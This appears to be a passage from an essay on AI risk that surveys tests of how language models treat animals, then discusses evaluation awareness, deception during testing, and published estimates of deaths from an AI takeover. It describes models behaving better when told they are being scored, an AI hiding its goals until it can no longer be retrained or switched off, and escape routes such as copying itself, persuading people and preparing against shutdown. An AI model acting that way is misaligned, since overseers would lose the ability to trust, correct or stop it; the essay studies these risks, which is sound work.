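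The researchers wrote two briefings. In one, they told the models that their score would depend on deliveries, teamwork and morality, without defining morality. In the other, they left morality out. With the moral briefing, the share of encounters in which a model drove over the animal ranged from 0.4 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 98.8 per cent for GPT-4o mini, a much older model. With the other briefing, the six models that reasoned before answering and had comparable results each drove over the animal in at least 84 per cent of encounters. Three of them, including Terra, drove over every animal they met. Going round had no disadvantage in about a fifth of encounters, so those three must have killed some animals that they could have spared without losing anything.

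That is the indifference model on a very small scale. It was only a game, though. The researchers told the models to treat it as real, but human players given the same instruction might also drive over imaginary pigs.

The concern the moral briefing produced was also easily weakened. The full briefing included four lines about how the tractor worked, and with them Claude Sonnet 5 ran down 18 per cent of the animals it met and Gemini 2.5 Flash 39 per cent. Without those lines, the figures fell to about 3 and 4 per cent. All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals. They killed boars more often than pigs, perhaps because a pig belongs to someone.

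Models can also do harm by giving customers what they ask for. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on booking outings. In one case, a customer wanted an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the options included a bullfight and a flamenco show. Choosing at random would have avoided harm to animals 65 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, at 64.7 per cent, and the two worst models scored 19 per cent. The researchers had deliberately made the harmful outing the best match for the request, so scores below chance don't prove that the models preferred to harm animals. When the researchers told the models that they worked for a company that valued animals, the scores rose by between 17 and 77 percentage points.

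The models avoided a swim with dolphins in Hawaii 83 per cent of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1 per cent. They tended to avoid activities whose effects on animals had received more public attention. The link is uncertain because there were only 13 outings, but it suggests that models have picked up people's tendency to protect some animals, such as pandas, more than others, such as earwigs.

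An older set of tests is more worrying for people. Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (*Speciesism in AI*, 2025) tested 17 models on 1,003 statements that treat animals as less important because of their species, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models recognised 86 per cent of the statements as speciesist but called only 34 per cent morally wrong. In another test, seven models had to choose between saving people and saving dogs or pigs from sinking boats. They nearly always chose to save one person, even over 100 animals.

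The same seven models then had to decide whether a human or a chimpanzee should get a life-saving medicine. When the two had equal mental abilities, all seven were neutral. When the chimpanzee was more capable, five favoured the chimpanzee, whereas human volunteers favoured the human every time. The researchers tentatively suggest that the models give more weight to mental ability than to species. If so, people would rank above pigs but below a superintelligence. But the question drew attention to mental ability, and nobody knows whether the models would apply the same standard to themselves.

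### Why good behaviour in tests isn't enough

Writers on AI distinguish final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues only as a means to something else. A model might spare a pig because it cares about pigs or because it thinks sparing pigs will raise its score. In the farming game, Claude Sonnet 5 ran 19 per cent of animals over when the researchers didn't tell it what they were measuring. The figure fell to 10 per cent when they told it it was in an evaluation, and to 0.6 per cent when they told it the treatment of animals counted. These figures don't show what it would do if it thought it wasn't being scored.

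A more capable AI might have a stronger reason to behave well in tests. If it wanted something its developers would object to, it would do best to hide this while they could still retrain it or switch it off. The Spaniards kept their promises to the Tlaxcalans while they still needed them as allies, so they would have passed a test of good faith in 1520.

An AI could also behave well without pretending and still turn out badly. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page that accompanies their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time isn't necessarily 95 per cent nice. Its goals may lead to kind behaviour only because its options in training are limited. A superintelligence that could reshape the world would have options that no one had tested.

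Bad test results are limited evidence too. A model that runs over imaginary boars might still go to great lengths for people, as the sinking-boat test suggests. But the tests do show that developers can't assume a model has learned a value just because they wanted it to. Anthropic admits that some of its intentions for Claude may not be realised, and it asks Claude not to undermine human efforts to correct it. That request matters more than any single value on the list because it would give people a chance to fix the others, though it also has to be learned through training.

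### Hinton's mother and baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, has proposed a more hopeful comparison than any in this history, that of a mother and her baby. He told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that any smart AI would quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He thought people should therefore stop trying to dominate AI and give it "maternal instincts" instead. He said a mother and her baby are the only example we have of "a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent thing".

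He is right that superior intelligence doesn't have to lead to neglect. The comparison is better than the one with mountain gorillas in an important respect, because a mother usually puts her baby's life ahead of most of her other goals, while the gorillas' protection depends on budgets.

However, evolution produced a mother's care for her baby over millions of years, because mothers who looked after their young left more descendants. An AI has no such history with people, so someone would have to design its care for them. Hinton's proposal therefore restates the problem of giving an AI the right goals without solving it.

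Babies also control very little. A baby can get its mother out of bed by crying, but it can't choose where the family lives or stop her from making a mistake. Babies eventually grow up and take charge of their own lives, whereas people might stay dependent on a superintelligent AI mother forever. Even if Hinton's plan worked, it could leave people safe but disempowered.

Hinton expects most caring AIs to want to keep their maternal instinct, because they wouldn't want people to die. That is plausible, since an agent usually has reason to protect its goals. But the same reasoning implies that an AI with a bad goal would resist attempts to change that goal, so developers would need to get the instinct right before the AI became powerful.

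### Progress measured in months

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in November 2026 that the length of task AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts a model as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours. Most of the tasks involve software. A doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the length by:

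2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10 a year

Hominin brains took about four million years to triple in size. Even the fast human cases were slow compared with AI. The native population of California took 10.3 years on average to halve, and in that time the length of tasks AI can complete would double 34 times at the current rate. But these numbers measure different things, and the trend may not last ten years. A model that can do a programmer's three-day task has not gained control of any land as a result.

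AI has also begun to speed up its own development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a METR investigation published on 5 November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. Human researchers still controlled the work and used the models mainly as assistants.

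Rapid change puts the weaker party at a serious disadvantage. In most cases where people protected animals or other people, they had years to count the victims, argue with officials and change the law, and they were still often too late. An AI that improved tenfold within a year would leave much less time. People could also use AI to defend themselves, but only if they could trust it. Physical limits might slow everything down, since better software can't greatly speed up processes such as the setting of concrete.

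### Would people see it coming?

The most common argument for calm relies on those physical limits. Richards and colleagues, who used the spread of plants to deny that intelligence decides which species survive, also argued in 2023 that any path to extinction by AI has visible checkpoints. They reasoned that a superintelligence would presumably know it still needed people for its power and chips, and would try to keep them alive. It could do without them only in a fully automated economy, which would require large advances in robotics as well as software. People could intervene at each major step, and could also refuse to give AI control of weapons of mass destruction. Richards and colleagues wrote that people control even the growth of AI's energy use, since "data centers do not build themselves".

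The philosopher Torben Swoboda and six co-authors tested this reasoning. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set it out as follows:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. These include people building it, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to terrible weapons and failing to shut it down.
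3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. So people can prevent the threat by making good decisions.

They think most of these checkpoints would fail, because all except the decision to build a superintelligence come after it exists. Once it existed, it could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks and store copies of itself in many places. It would also expect people to try to switch it off, and would prepare for that.

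Their reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks that pulling the plug would be easy, but it is less convincing about the automated economy. An AI that had made a fortune on the stock market could buy human help or get it by trickery, but it would still need people to build its power stations. The conquest of Mexico suggests that such help might be enough, because Cortés depended on his local allies throughout the war and they didn't use that dependence to stop him.

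Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoint before superintelligence more promising, but it requires people to recognise that a system is about to become dangerous and then agree not to build it. Models have gained abilities their developers didn't predict. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems, but no leading laboratory paused.

Some AI laboratories have since said they want to stop or slow down, which no settler company in Tasmania did. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI have supported him. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, and President Donald Trump disagreed.

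People can use a chance to intervene only if they recognise it. The Tasmanians' best time to resist passed before the danger was obvious, but people today can at least learn from Tasmania's history.

### How much electricity AI could use

Electricity use is one of the easier indicators to track. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. It projects that they will use 1,000 by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI responsible for about three quarters of the increase. The world uses roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours a year, so data centres' share would rise from under 2 per cent to a little over 3 per cent of today's total.

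We can work out when data centres would use as much electricity as the whole world uses today if their demand kept doubling after 2030. This is arithmetic and not a forecast:

Number of doublings = log2(30,000/1,000) ≈ 4.9

| Doubling time after 2030 | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | 24.5 | Around 2055 |
| One year | 4.9 | Around 2035 |

Doubling every five years would roughly continue the projected pace. Doubling every year would require construction on a scale no one has managed, and delays in connecting data centres to the grid already limit their growth. Annual doubling might become possible if machines could build power stations and more machines without human workers.

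If data centres' electricity use doubled every year, it would reach 4,000 terawatt-hours in 2032, about 13 per cent of today's world total. Many people would find that tolerable, yet three years later data centres would use slightly more than today's world total. Growth could continue beyond that, and after about 20 doublings from the 2030 level, demand would equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the planet would become too hot for people well before then.

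Machines, unlike the people who took over the horses' pasture, don't need a habitable planet. This difference suggests danger, but metering the machines' electricity use could reveal that danger while people still controlled the supply.

### The price of sparing people

The size of such an economy could also help people, because the more an AI had, the smaller the share it would need to give up for them. Ryan Greenblatt estimates that share in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative subject. He supposes that misaligned AIs have taken over and want to expand their industry as fast as possible, first on Earth and then across space. If they had no motive to keep people alive, the AIs would kill everyone in the process, perhaps by boiling the oceans or taking the biosphere apart for materials.

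Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would probably slow the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Nearly everything such AIs could ever use lies far beyond the Earth, so he estimates that they would lose well under a billionth of their long-run resources to the delay. Paul Christiano had earlier made a similar estimate in his reply to Soares, and noted that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. A billionth would be about $100,000 a year.

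AIs that cared very slightly about humans might still do very little for them. Preserving the Earth's environment would take more resources than keeping people alive in a shelter. Scanning people's brains and running them as computer programs might take even less, perhaps a trillionth of the AIs' resources.

Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that AIs that took over would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. They might care themselves, or they might expect compensation from someone else who cared, such as aliens they met later. But he thinks there is about a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. The AIs might be so impatient that even a month mattered to them, or be locked in a race in which none could risk slowing down. Or they might never get round to it, as people and organisations seldom act on their smallest priorities. A slight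 motive would therefore exist and be enough in roughly 70 per cent of takeovers (0.85 × 0.8).

He then adjusts for cases in which AIs care a lot or don't want to expand quickly, and adds two other causes of death:

| Cause | Chance of extinction, given a takeover |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion hasn't already caused extinction |
| AIs that want people dead or drastically changed | 4% |

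Together these come to about 25 per cent after rounding. In the remaining 75 per cent of takeovers, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, so the average share of people killed is:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

The figure of about 50 per cent is an average over very different outcomes, from almost no deaths to extinction, and applies only if AIs take over. Greenblatt adds that any survivors would be disempowered.

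Most of the good news depends on the estimate of an 85 per cent chance that AIs would care at least a little. A commenter on the notes accepted the general argument but put that chance at no more than 10 or 15 per cent. At 15 per cent, a slight motive would exist and be enough in only about 12 per cent of takeovers. Counting past cases can't settle which number is better, because both are guesses about minds that don't exist yet.

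The farming game offers a little evidence on whether AIs would act on tiny priorities. Three models spared most animals when a briefing mentioned morality but killed them all when it didn't, even when the detour carried no penalty. They could evidently recognise a reason to spare an animal, but it had no effect unless someone pointed it out. A superintelligence would presumably be better at keeping track of what it wanted, but the ease of sparing people wouldn't protect them if it never considered doing so.

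### An AI that cares about nothing human

In the essay where he compares people with horses, Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to people wouldn't ignore the Earth just because there is so much energy elsewhere, since it could use both the Earth and the rest of the universe. He says it would consume the biosphere if that yielded more energy than it took to collect. Even if it didn't, the AI might surround the sun with machines to capture its output, and the Earth would freeze.

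Soares recalled, without having checked in years, that burning a square metre of biosphere releases about ten times as much energy as the sunlight that falls on it in a day. If that is right, an AI that burned the biosphere would gain about ten days' worth of sunlight, once. Christiano called this a rounding error compared with what the AI would lose by slowing down to keep the Earth habitable. But a completely indifferent AI would take even a tiny gain, because it would have no reason to forgo it.

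Soares and Greenblatt agree about the indifferent AI but disagree about how likely complete indifference is. The indifference model holds only if the AI's concern for people is less than a billionth of its concern for everything else, or if that concern fails in one of the ways Greenblatt describes. Road builders are not that indifferent even to ants, since some would move a stake an inch to save a nest if they lost nothing by it.

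### Whether slight concern would be the right kind

Yudkowsky and Soares think that people who put their hopes in an AI caring slightly about humans imagine that concern too simply. They don't expect an AI to pick up a preference for every idea it reads about. But they suppose, for the sake of argument, that it acquires a small wish for "free people getting what they want" and devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe to it.

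An AI that cared about people could still harm them in many ways. It might grant every request without safeguards until someone asked it to destroy humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever. It might decide that nearly all life forms count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Its other goals would also interfere, so it might preserve people only after altering them to suit its preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and expect the real outcome to be stranger. They conclude that people would get nothing good from an AI unless it cared about them in just the right way.

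Many of their examples leave somebody alive, but they can still bear on Greenblatt's estimate of deaths, because he counts it as death if an AI changes people drastically without their informed consent. He thinks AIs are unlikely to want such things. He expects that an AI that thought carefully about its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people now alive.

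AI's origin makes it harder to judge whether it would be indifferent to people. Almost everything a language model is trained on involves people, so its goals are more likely to involve them than a builder's are to involve ants. That raises the chance that it would have some concern for people, but also that it would take a strange or hostile interest in them. It might try to improve people, for example, which a builder who doesn't care about ants would never try to do to them.

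### People can fight back

Ants can't build a rival to the humans who harm them, but people who had built one superintelligence might build another. Soares gives this as a separate reason for an AI to kill them, since the second system could threaten the first even if people alone could not. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than guarding against this forever. A commenter replied that a powerful AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, and that running them would take few resources compared with feeding the person. If that is right, people would pose little threat to a secure AI. An AI that had only just taken power, or hadn't quite finished doing so, might not have enough resources for the guards.

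Levin, replying to Greenblatt's estimates in 2026, argued that people probably wouldn't die passively as a side effect of industry. If they learned that an AI was about to boil the oceans, they would fight it as hard as they could. They would either defeat it before it became too strong or be exterminated as a threat. For billions to die by accident while others survived, the AI would have to disempower everybody almost instantly. It would also have to care enough about people to take power without killing them, but not enough to avoid killing billions afterwards.

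Levin therefore expects either few deaths or nearly total ones:

| Outcome | Levin's probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant kept as if in a zoo | 29% |
| Superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people | 8% |
| It kills fewer than 1% | 63% |

He compares this with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of crash severity kills some passengers but not all. He adds that an army can protect civilians from massacre until it collapses, after which the killing may be sudden and enormous.

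Levin says his figures imply that an AI takeover would kill about 89 per cent of people in expectation, compared with Greenblatt's 50 per cent. The gap may come partly from what each counts. Levin's number matches his first two rows if about half of people die in the second: (29 + 4) ÷ 37 ≈ 0.89. That would leave out any takeover that killed fewer than 1 per cent, whereas Greenblatt includes takeovers with almost no deaths.

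History doesn't support such a sharp division. In most of the human cases, the victims fought back and lost a large majority of their people, but a remnant survived. The Spaniards didn't exterminate the Maya for resisting, and the Tasmanian government exiled the last fighters instead of killing them. But the colonisers could not easily have killed everyone, and some of them objected to the killing. Levin's expectation is more reasonable for an AI that could easily kill everyone and had no objection to doing so, though less reasonable if the AI were so powerful that survivors posed no threat, because it would gain nothing by hunting them down.

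His objection is strongest against the comparison of people to ants under a road. If he is right, most of the deaths would come from rivalry, as many of the later deaths in Tasmania did, and indifference would explain only how the conflict started.

Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would be so coldly calculating. He thinks that when today's models defy people, it is usually because they have slipped into a deluded or deliberately malicious character. They could have learned such characters from human stories, so an AI trained on human writing might pick up the hostility of a fictional AI like Skynet as well as human moral philosophy. Most writers on superintelligence dismiss hostility as a motive.

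The change of motive also makes Greenblatt's billionth less reassuring. That figure is what AIs would lose through a short delay once they had already won. During a struggle, an AI that spared the people trying to shut it down could lose everything it wanted. Greenblatt thinks that very slight concern for people would probably do little to reduce deaths from the takeover itself. People's ability to resist is therefore their best protection before an AI becomes too powerful to stop, but if they start resisting too late, it gives the AI a reason to kill them.
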